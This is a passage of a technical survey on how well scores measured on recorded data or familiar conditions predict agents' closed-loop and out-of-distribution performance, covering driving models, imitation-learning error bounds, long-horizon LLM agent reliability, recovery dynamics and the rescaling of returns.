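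The two best error measures from 2018 did worse here. The left-straight-right measure had a 0.22 correlation with the Driving Score. The other measure counts frames where the steering error exceeds 10% of the expert's steering angle. Its correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.64 in the earlier study. These figures are low for models that vary so widely in driving quality.

Aich and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more weight to frames on which the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on each frame with different units switched off, multiply the frame's error by a power of the variance of the outputs, and then add several of these weighted errors together. The measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, or an R² of about 0.48.

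That figure is probably optimistic as a guide to new models, because Aich and colleagues optimized the weights in the final sum and describe no separate group of models on which they checked the result. They did try different sources for the uncertainty estimates. Estimates from one fixed model gave 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long it had trained, and estimates from a group of separately trained models gave 0.80. But these comparisons don't test the fitted weights on new models. In a smaller trial with a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, the plain average error predicted the Driving Score better than its uncertainty-weighted version.

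The state distribution is only one reason that results on recordings differ from results in driving, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists several others. Open-loop measures often penalize a valid alternative to the recorded path, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Closed-loop results also depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

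The scoring rules can differ as well. Of the eight systems Wang and colleagues compared, SafeDrive ranked third on the newer recorded-data score but fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best safety scores on recordings, but it drove cautiously, and the closed-loop test penalized slow driving. That drop in rank could occur without any difference in the states the systems met. The older path-distance measure is a weaker predictor than Wang and colleagues reported. The seven pairs of results they list give a rank correlation of about −0.14, not −0.36.

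*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 technical report from Waymo, reports a contrary result. Researchers trained a series of models of the same kind with increasing amounts of computing power, then gave each the same amount of further training as a driving policy. Closed-loop failures fell along a power law as computing power increased, much as the open-loop error did. Models in such a series differ mainly in scale, so they may make similar errors in similar places, which would explain why better scores on recordings went with better driving. Models with different designs and training methods have more ways to reach the same score on recordings.

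### Recorded scores in new conditions

The open-loop score can also be measured out of distribution (OOD). In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) trained environment models, which are networks that predict the next state and reward, for three simulated robot tasks. A policy can train inside such a model instead of in the real task. They trained each model on recordings of five demonstrators, then scored it by the probability it assigned to the actual outcomes in recordings of other demonstrators. They then trained policies inside the models and measured the policies' returns in the original simulator.

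The models with better OOD scores did not produce policies with higher returns. A likely reason is that a policy trained inside a model moves toward states where the model predicts high reward, including states where the prediction is wrong and that no demonstrator visited. The held-out recordings may therefore lack the states that determine the return.

This is only weak evidence that there is no relation. The practice runs began from states in each model's own training data, so the starting points differed between experiments. Returns also varied a lot between repeated runs. In one setting with a simulated running robot, the average return over three runs was 6,687 with a standard deviation of 4,888, a spread large enough to hide a modest correlation.

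### When both scores are returns

Most of these studies provide data for the open-to-closed plot. On the return plot, part of the problem disappears because the drifting policy drives off the familiar road too. Its ID return is 128 meters, compared with 250 for the wobbling policy. ID return already includes the effects of the states each policy's actions lead to on familiar roads, so a low correlation between recorded error and driving is weak evidence about whether the points on the return plot fall on a line.

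A second identity isolates what remains. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) states it for episodes of fixed length, and the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* treat it as another version of the performance difference lemma, with one policy in two environments. If the starting states are the same,

$$R_{\text{OOD}}(\pi) = R_{\text{ID}}(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

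The average is over the states $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes in the new environment. The loss $\ell_t^\pi$ is how much worse the outcome of one action is in the new environment than it would have been in the familiar one. The outcome includes the immediate reward and the value of the next state, which is the reward $\pi$ would go on to collect from that state in the familiar environment.

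An agent's ID return is its horizontal position on the return plot, and the sum is how far it falls below the diagonal. Agents with the same ID return can fall by different amounts, because the sum depends on which states each agent visits and how well it would have done from those states.

Suppose two policies both drive all 250 meters of the familiar road, one keeping to the left of the lane and the other to the right. The new road is identical except for a patch of loose gravel on the left side at the halfway point. A car that hits the gravel skids off the road 40% of the time. The policy that keeps left therefore loses an average of 40% of the remaining 125 meters, and its average return falls to 200 meters. The policy that keeps right still drives 250. A closed-loop test on the familiar road would reveal the difference between the policies only if the tester recorded the car's position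 in the lane as well as its return.

If the gravel instead covers the whole lane, every car meets it. If every car is also equally likely to skid, each policy's success rate falls to 60% of its old value. The dots then lie exactly on a straight line on ordinary percentage axes, but on probit axes they form a curve. Going from 50% to 84% on the familiar road raises the OOD score by 0.54 probit units, while going from 84% to 97.7% raises it by only 0.21, though each step is one probit unit on the familiar road.

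Codevilla and colleagues also reported closed-loop success in both towns for 15 networks, enough for a small return plot. The rank correlation between success rates in the two towns is about 0.68. The four weakest networks in the training town, with success rates from 44% to 68%, completed at most 12% of their trips in the new town. The five strongest, with rates of 88% or higher, completed between 8% and 56%.

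The plot has a bend and probably some scatter. Two networks each completed 92% of their trips in the training town, but in the new town one completed 2 of 25 and the other 14 of 25. That gap is too large to be chance, though most of the smaller gaps could be. The new town also looked different, with rain and a low sun, so the networks may have differed in how well they interpreted the images rather than in which states they reached.

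### Starting from another agent's states

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, removed that ambiguity by leaving the environment unchanged. They trained 160 agents to move four simulated robots (a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant), with ten agents for each combination of robot and training algorithm. They then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run. They counted a test as a failure if the simulator ended the run early, for example because the robot had fallen over.

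Humanoid agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed when started from 3.9% of their own states and from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For SAC, another standard algorithm, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%. The agents had learned different ways of staying upright. Each held its upper body in its own fixed posture, so an agent that took over from another had to move from that agent's posture to its own. The states of six humanoid agents barely overlapped when plotted. The ant is much harder to tip over, and SAC agents controlling it failed from only 2.7% of other SAC agents' states.

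The 38.0% average for SAC humanoids had a standard deviation of 33.9 points, so the robot might seldom fall or usually fall, depending on the pair of agents. In the ordinary test, the standard deviation of these agents' returns was only about 4% of their average. Their closed-loop scores were therefore almost the same from familiar states but varied widely from unfamiliar ones.

Lan and colleagues let humanoid agents trained with SAC start some training runs from states they had reached in earlier runs. When started from other SAC agents' states, these agents failed 5.8% of the time, down from 38.0%. Their ordinary return hardly changed, rising from 5,650 to 5,899. On a plot of performance in new conditions against performance in familiar ones, this change in training moved the agents almost straight up.

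Placing an agent in states that another agent reached is a harsher test than most changes of environment. The agent may never enter those states on its own, so a failure there matters only when something such as a slope, a shove or a handover from a human driver pushes it off its usual path.

The states an agent meets depend on its policy, which is a reason to expect both a curve and scatter on the return plot. Scatter is the larger problem for prediction. A shift that every agent meets in the same way mainly changes the shape of the relation, but a shift confined to some states produces scatter, because agents can earn the same ID return while visiting different states. The scatter should be small among agents that learned from the same demonstrations with similar networks, and large among agents that each found their own way to do the task, as the humanoids did.

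## How errors add up over an episode and how agents recover

The drifting car in the lane-keeping example left its lane only after ten errors in a row, and one correction before then would have kept it in the lane. In other tasks, a single error is enough to fail. How fast an agent's success rate falls as a task gets longer, and how it changes when test conditions shift, depends on how often the agent makes errors and on what happens after them.

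### When one error ends the episode

The simplest model assumes that an agent goes wrong at each step with the same probability $e$, whatever happened earlier, and that one error fails the episode. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, its success rate is

$$S = (1-e)^H.$$

Over a 100-step episode, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step succeeds 90% of the time, and one with 99.0% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time.

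The log of the success rate is $H\log(1-e)$, so every step contributes the same amount. Suppose a shift multiplies that contribution by the same number $k$ for every agent. For small error rates, this is nearly the same as multiplying each agent's error rate by $k$. Then

$$S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}}^{\,k}.$$

With $k = 2$, ID success rates of 90%, 50% and 20% become OOD rates of 81%, 25% and 4%. Every agent's OOD score is the same function of its ID score, so there is no scatter. On probit axes the function curves gently, with a slope of 1.13 between ID success rates of 99% and 90% and 1.32 between 20% and 5%. Someone with a few dozen noisy measurements would probably draw a straight line through them. The curve is easier to see with $k = 5$, where the slope is about 1.4 at the top of the range and 1.8 between 50% and 20%.

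The relation is exactly straight on another pair of axes. Taking logs twice gives

$$\log(-\log S_{\text{OOD}}) = \log(-\log S_{\text{ID}}) + \log k,$$

which is a line with slope 1 and offset $\log k$. Statisticians call this the complementary log-log scale.

A classifier's line would also produce a roughly constant $k$. Suppose that single-step accuracies lie on a probit line with slope 1 and offset −0.2. A per-step accuracy of 99.9% ID then becomes 99.81% OOD, and the success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%. A per-step accuracy of 99.0% becomes 98.3%, and success falls from 37% to 18%. The implied values of $k$ are 1.9 and 1.7. Compounding alone therefore changes the shape of the relation between ID and OOD scores but leaves it predictable.

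Compounding also enlarges small deviations. Suppose two agents are both 99.9% accurate per step in familiar conditions. If the shift lowers one to 99.0% and the other to 98.7%, they succeed 37% and 27% of the time. On the probit scale, the gap grows from 0.10 for single steps to 0.27 for whole episodes. A tester would have to grade about 10,000 steps from each agent to be reasonably sure that their per-step accuracies differ. Even a per-step deviation of 0.05 probit units, the typical size in the simulation by Miller and colleagues, would lower a 37% success rate to 32%.

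Compounding errors widen the gaps between agents on the in-distribution (ID) axis too, so R² need not fall. But predictions become less precise: even when per-step results appear to fall exactly on a line, an agent's predicted success rate can still be uncertain by 10 points.

### How much an error can cost an imitator

Not every error is fatal, and research on imitation learning has worked out bounds on what errors can cost. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the expert's states in which the policy picks a wrong action, and $R_{\max}$ the range of the total reward. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

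$$\text{lost return} \le R_{\max} \cdot H \cdot \epsilon.$$

Until its first error, the policy stays in the same states as the expert, so $\epsilon$ is the right error rate there. The chance of any error in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$, and an error can lose at most the full reward, $R_{\max}$. If the only reward is 1 for success, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps can reduce success by at most 10 percentage points. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative.

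If the policy can earn or lose one unit at every step, $R_{\max}$ equals $H$ and the bound grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. A model with a 1% error rate when it sees the correct previous item makes an expected 1 mistake over 100 steps, but 29 when it has to rely on its own outputs. The formula for the example fits a sequence in which an error makes every later answer wrong until another error reverses it.

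Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A policy first learns from recordings of an expert. Then the policy acts, the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and these examples are added to the data for the next round of training. After enough rounds, the policy has trained on the states that its own errors lead to.

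Their guarantee uses $u$, the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right afterward. If the policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, it loses at most $uH\epsilon$ in return. This follows from the performance difference lemma, since errors occur in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $H$ steps and each lowers the return by at most $u$. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $u = 5$, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the policy loses at most 5 units of return. If an error can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than the older one.

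A shift can hurt recovery by raising either $u$ or $\epsilon$. An icy road raises $u$ because even an expert driver can't correct a skid there. On a dry road in an unfamiliar town, the expert could still correct the skid, but the policy may not choose the right actions, which raises $\epsilon$ in the states that follow an error.

### Demonstrations that remove the effect of length

The bound of Ross and Bagnell makes long tasks look much harder to imitate than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the length of the task can drop out entirely if training minimizes the log loss. This loss is the sum of $\log(1/p)$ over the recorded steps, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. With $n$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the lost return is, with probability at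 least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{8\,R_{\max}\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $140/n$. So 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss below 10 points, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. Two policies that start in the same state meet the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the episode is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate this chance, and the log loss bounds it for the whole episode.

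This is consistent with the formula $(1-e)^H$. Demonstrations of longer tasks contain more steps to learn from, so with the same number of demonstrations, the per-step error $e$ shrinks about as fast as the horizon $H$ grows, and $H \cdot e$ stays about the same.

The result holds only if the total reward has a fixed range, the expert is among the candidate policies, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the policy learned a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates would grow with the horizon, and so would the loss. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Foster and colleagues trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player, and in both cases the gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon.

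All of this concerns the environment where the expert recorded the demonstrations, so it applies to the ID axis of the return plot. Two policies that match the expert equally well along its usual path can behave quite differently when a shift pushes them off it, and the theorem does not limit that difference.

### Actions that are never exactly right

A robot arm moves by continuous amounts, and no imitator matches a continuous action exactly, so the chance of an exact match, on which Foster and colleagues build their argument, is useless as a measure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied imitation of a smooth, deterministic expert in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly without any correction by the policy. They proved that in some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator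 makes larger errors during execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the available recordings. Each has its own expert, who keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not copy either expert. An imitator that copies well therefore amplifies its own small errors in at least one of the systems.

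If a policy's corrections enlarge every deviation by 5% per step, a deviation of 1 millimeter grows to about 13 centimeters after 100 steps. At 3% per step, it grows to only about 2 centimeters. The two policies might look almost the same on the expert's recordings, where deviations stay tiny.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways to avoid exponential growth in errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions and carries them all out before checking the state again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions with the kind of model used to generate images and can represent several different ways of acting. In a simulation of a difficult stable system, ordinary imitation built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Random actions beat all the learned policies in the long run because the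 system damped disturbances by itself. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the exponential growth, which fits the finding by Codevilla and colleagues that turned cameras and noisy steering made scores on recorded data more informative.

These bounds give the worst case for an imitator, and its actual loss may be anywhere below them. The size of this range matters for the return plot because the same error on recordings is compatible with losses that stay constant, grow in proportion to the horizon, grow with its square or grow exponentially, depending on the system and on how the policy behaves after an error.

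### Measured success on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how the success of language-model agents changes with task length. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for 23,392 episodes in total. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which are the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and retries. With the plainer scaffold, mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

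Khanal and colleagues compared two models' scores with what independent errors would predict, and concluded that reliability decays faster than that. If long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones, Qwen3 30B's score should fall from 75.8% on short tasks to $0.758^4 = 33\%$ on long ones, but it scored 22.2%. If medium tasks take twice as many steps as short ones, Mistral Nemo's score should fall from 53.5% on short tasks to 29% on medium ones, but it scored 12.1%.

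The other models do not support this. The mean success rate raised to the fourth power is 34%, far below the measured 50.5%. Averaging before taking the power exaggerates the difference, but calculating each model separately still gives a mean prediction of 46%, and eight of the ten models exceeded their own predictions on long tasks. On medium tasks, six of the ten fell below their predictions, two of them by less than two points. Success fell steeply at first and then leveled off, so the decline did not accelerate.

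The comparison also depends on how many steps the tasks take. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes can need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but document work fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Part of the decline occurs because some long tasks are harder from the start, not because errors add up. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it had finished even the first part of the task 1% of the time on short tasks and 25% of the time on very long ones.

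Even within this one set of tasks, short-task scores predicted long-task scores imperfectly. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between success rates on short and very long tasks is about 0.80. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored similarly on short tasks (74.7% and 75.8%) but 54.5% and 34.3% on very long ones, a gap that chance does not easily explain. Over the long and very long tasks together, both scored about 12% on software work, but on web research Llama scored 68.2% and Qwen 27.3%.

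A scaffold that let the models keep notes didn't help them get back on course. On the longer tasks, it lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space.

### Errors within a single run

Comparing tasks of different lengths mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, separated the two with artificial tasks that vary the number of steps but keep the kind of step the same. In one task, the model tracks account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time, each revealing the next. Mittal tested nine models over 10,664 runs and compared three formulas for how success declines with length. The geometric form, $(1-e)^H$, fitted best in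 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

In the remaining combinations, success seems to drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with sixteen. If its errors had been independent, 87% at eight steps would have become 76% at sixteen. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, but sampling noise can't explain a drop this large.

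Mittal also found that, in the longer runs, average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and that models rarely recovered after an error. Mittal interprets this as a risk of error that rises during the run. But accuracy would fall even if that risk stayed constant, because a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too. If a model had a constant 1% chance per step of going wrong and never recovered, it would be right on about 85% of the steps in the first third of a 100-step run and 43% in the last third.

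The length of the text the models had to read does not seem to explain the decline. When Mittal shortened the history they saw, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. The cuts removed information that the models had produced and still needed.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude read 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and mark the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from one collection, this fault occurred, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. If faults arrived at a constant rate, a median this early would mean nearly four faults per run on average, and about nine in ten failed runs would contain a second one. But the annotations list a second independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs. Faults therefore seem to cluster near the beginning, where agents plan the work and write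 down their assumptions.

In 68 of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents notice an early mistake and go on to succeed.

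### Whether the failure rate stays constant

If the risk of failure were the same at every step, it would be easy to predict how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant failure rate per minute of human working time to explain data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR had measured how long people take to complete research and engineering tasks and recorded which tasks each model could do. Under a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and each model has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply 80% success at 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of parts, that failing any part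 fails the whole task, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then refitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale, and $\kappa$ sets the direction in which the failure rate changes. $\kappa = 1$ gives Ord's constant rate, and $\kappa < 1$ means the failure rate falls with time. Every model had a $\kappa$ clearly below 1, mostly close to 0.6. Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

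The difference matters most far from the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. At four times that length, the constant rate predicts 6% success and a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$ predicts 20%. At a tenth of that length, the predictions are 93% and 84%. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right at the extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which they predict 99% success.

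Mixing easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate, as Ord pointed out in 2025, so a falling rate does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent's per-step accuracy is 99.9% in half of the tasks and 95% in the other half. The agent succeeds on 79% of ten-step tasks. If the failure rate were constant, it would succeed on 10% of 100-step tasks, but the mixture gives 46%, nearly all of it from the easy half. The same effect may explain Mittal's results, where average per-step accuracy is 0.61 but projected success at eight steps is 42%. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives only 2%, but average success over strong and weak models on easy and hard tasks would fall much more slowly.

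The return plot depends less on whether the failure rate is constant than on whether it follows the same pattern over time for every agent. Under a Weibull curve, $\log(-\log S) = \kappa\log t - \kappa\log\lambda$. If all agents have the same $\kappa$ and a shift divides every agent's $\lambda$ by the same factor, all the points move by the same amount on complementary log-log axes and still form a straight line. The clustering of $\kappa$ near 0.6 is encouraging, although the estimates for single models are noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a $\kappa$ closer to the human value of about 0.37, but the fit put it with the other agents.

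### Fewer steps that matter, and steps that get checked

The exponent in $(1-e)^H$ may be the wrong number. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the tokens a language model produces (the short pieces of text it writes one at a time) carry almost no risk, since grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them. By their reading of earlier measurements, 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If $m$ of the $n$ tokens are of this kind, the chance that the whole text is correct is about

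$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^{m}\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-m},$$

where $e_{\text{other}}$ is close to zero. For 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 1% each, the simple formula gives a success rate of 0.004%. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk, the rate is 40%.

Arbuzov and colleagues further suppose that $m$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $m$ were the square root of $n$, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would raise $m$ from 10 to 100 and lower the success rate from 90% to 37%. Under the simple formula, the success rate would fall from 37% to practically zero. They describe the argument as a synthesis of other people's results, and they have not measured the quantities in their formula together or fitted it to data. The outcome of an agent's episode could plausibly also depend on a few decisions, such as which file to edit or whether a test result is trustworthy. A tester would then have to count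 those decisions instead of steps, and there is no agreed way to do so.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, provide the clearest evidence that the error rate per step need not rise in longer tasks. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. They gave language models the rules, a strategy and the current position, and asked for one move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. However, each test started from a correct position, so it measured new errors but not the consequences of earlier ones. The models also had all the information they needed for the move, which Mittal's shortened histories did not guarantee.

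Their system then solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move it collected answers from GPT-4.1-mini until one answer led by three votes, and it threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, a move is right with probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3}.$$

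With $p = 99.9\%$, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and with $p = 99\%$ it gives 34%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero in both cases. The scaffold handles recovery by using voting to remove errors before they can affect the next position.

Voting helps only when repeated attempts produce different errors. Most errors in this puzzle did differ, though one move took 18 rounds to decide. In a new environment, an agent that misunderstands its instructions may give the same wrong answer every time, and voting would then confirm the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict the agents' reliability.

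### Two agents that recover differently

A small model shows how recovery affects the relation between ID and OOD success. At any point, an agent is on track, in error, or failed. At each step, an agent on track falls into error with probability $q$. An agent in error gets back on track with probability $r$, fails permanently with probability $b$, and otherwise stays in error. The episode succeeds if the agent has not failed by the end of step 100.

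A low-error agent has $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, while a fast-recovery agent has $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.25$. Both have $b = 0.05$. The fast-recovery agent makes errors three times as often but recovers from them at five times the rate. In familiar conditions the two agents succeed almost equally often, 65% and 64% of the time.

An error ends in failure with probability $b/(r+b)$, so the chance of a fatal error at each step is roughly

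$$q \cdot \frac{b}{r+b}.$$

For the low-error agent, this is 1% times one half. For the fast-recovery agent, it is 3% times one sixth. Both come to 0.5%.

| Conditions | Low-error agent | Fast-recovery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 65% | 64% |
| Errors twice as frequent | 44% | 43% |
| Recovery chance cut to a fifth | 51% | 31% |

A shift that doubles $q$ for both agents, such as a noisier camera, doubles both fatal-error rates, so the rates stay equal, as they would if one error ended the episode. A shift that cuts $r$ to a fifth of its value raises the low-error agent's fatal-error rate by two thirds, because its errors now end in failure five times out of six instead of half the time. The same shift triples the fast-recovery agent's rate, because its errors now end in failure half the time instead of one time in six.

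On the return plot, the two agents have nearly the same horizontal position but lie 20 points apart vertically. No rescaling of the axes can bring them together, because the ID success rate determines only the combination of $q$, $r$ and $b$, not their separate values. The gap grows with episode length. Over 20 steps, the agents succeed 95% and 92% of the time in familiar conditions, and the same shift lowers these rates to 94% and 86%, a gap of 8 points.

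Some shifts are likely to damage recovery in particular. A policy trained on successful demonstrations has little data on the states that follow a mistake. The humanoid agents of Lan and colleagues had a similar weakness in unfamiliar states. They seldom failed from states they had reached themselves but often failed from states other agents had reached. A language-model agent may rely on error messages it has learned to interpret to recover, so a new tool that words its messages differently could make each error harder to fix without changing the error rate.

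A tester can easily tell the two agents apart by counting errors as well as successes. Over 100 familiar steps, the low-error agent averages about 0.8 errors per episode and the fast-recovery agent about 2.2. None of the language-model studies above estimated $q$, $r$ and $b$ separately in both familiar and new conditions, so the amount of scatter that recovery causes in practice is unknown. It should be smaller among agents that share a scaffold with the same checks and retry rules, because the scaffold partly determines $r$.

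## Bounded and two-peaked returns

In the recovery model, a shift put the low-error agent 20 points ahead of the fast-recovery agent. A tester who ran each agent for 50 episodes in the new conditions would have about a 50% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the tester had recorded total reward instead of success, the size of the gap would also depend on how the task assigns rewards. Testers seldom face either problem with classifiers.

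### Floors, ceilings and rescaling

A classifier's accuracy and an agent's return both have limits, but accuracy always runs from 0 to 100%, while the limits of a return depend on the task and may be unknown. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks from two collections. In one, the DeepMind Control Suite, the reward rules keep every return between 0 and 1,000. They could not easily calculate the limits for the other, so they used the lowest and highest returns their agents earned.

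Researchers who test agents on Atari video games usually rescale each score so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Agents can score far above 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) mentions two agents with rescaled scores above 50 on the game James Bond.

Without a ceiling on scores, one game can account for much of an average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, first reported that their agent averaged 1,010% of the human score over 57 Atari games. The test episodes for one game, Atlantis, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. With the limit applied, the Atlantis score fell from 22,824% to 5,199% and the average over all 57 games fell to 701%, while the median stayed at 178%. A single episode can also dominate an average. If nine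 episodes earn 1,000 points each and the tenth earns 91,000, the average is 10,000, and the tenth episode supplies 91% of it.

The right rescaling depends on the kind of score. A success rate counts yes-or-no outcomes, as accuracy does, so the probit scale is a natural first choice. The complementary log-log scale is better if one error ends the episode, because it makes the relation $S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}}^{\,k}$ exactly straight. With $k = 5$ and nine agents with ID success rates of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%, a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.71 on ordinary percentage axes and 0.998 on probit axes.

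Agents that never succeed cannot be placed on either scale, because the probit of 0 is minus infinity. One fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every agent's count. An agent with no successes then scores −2.33 after 50 episodes and −3.09 after 500, so the weakest agents' positions depend on the number of test episodes.

Partial credit also has a known minimum and maximum, but it combines several outcomes into one score. If the bottle-shelving robot averages two of its four points, it may always turn the bottle upright and never get it onto the shelf, or it may do the whole job half the time. Testers can distinguish these cases by plotting each stage's success rate on its own probit axis. They can also apply the probit to the average score, but the classifier theory doesn't predict a straight line in that case.

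Testers can rescale a return with known limits to a fraction of its possible range and treat it like partial credit. If the upper limit is unknown and they use the best observed return instead, the best agent scores exactly 1, where the probit is infinite. A logarithm works for returns that span several orders of magnitude, and it turns a proportional loss (such as every agent losing 30%) into a straight line. It is undefined for returns of zero or less, which some simulated robots earn.

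Rescaling scores so that a random player gets 0 and a human gets 1 leaves R² unchanged on a single game, because it only shifts and stretches the axis. The rescaling matters when testers average over games, because it determines how much each game counts. The choice of average also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of Atari algorithms changed with the summary statistic. On a single task, rank correlation avoids the problem of choosing a scale because it uses only the order of the scores.

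### Why episode returns often have two peaks

Suppose a simulated walker earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and the episode ends if it falls. It has a 1% chance of falling at each of the first 100 steps, while it finds its balance, and no chance afterward. The walker earns 1,000 in 37% of episodes and less than 100 in the rest. Its average return is about 390, but it never earns that in a single episode.

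If the walker instead had a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, it would also finish 37% of the time, but its failures would spread over the whole range, leaving only the peak at the ceiling. Two peaks appear when failures come early or at one hard spot. Task rules also help produce them, such as ending the episode at a fall, which is common practice, as *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes, and adds jumps to the return.

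Most reinforcement-learning methods keep track of only the average return. Bellemare and colleagues proposed learning the whole distribution. Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return after action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. If the next state is sometimes a fall and sometimes a steady stride, $Z$ is a mixture of the two outcomes, and the mixture passes backward to all the states that lead there.

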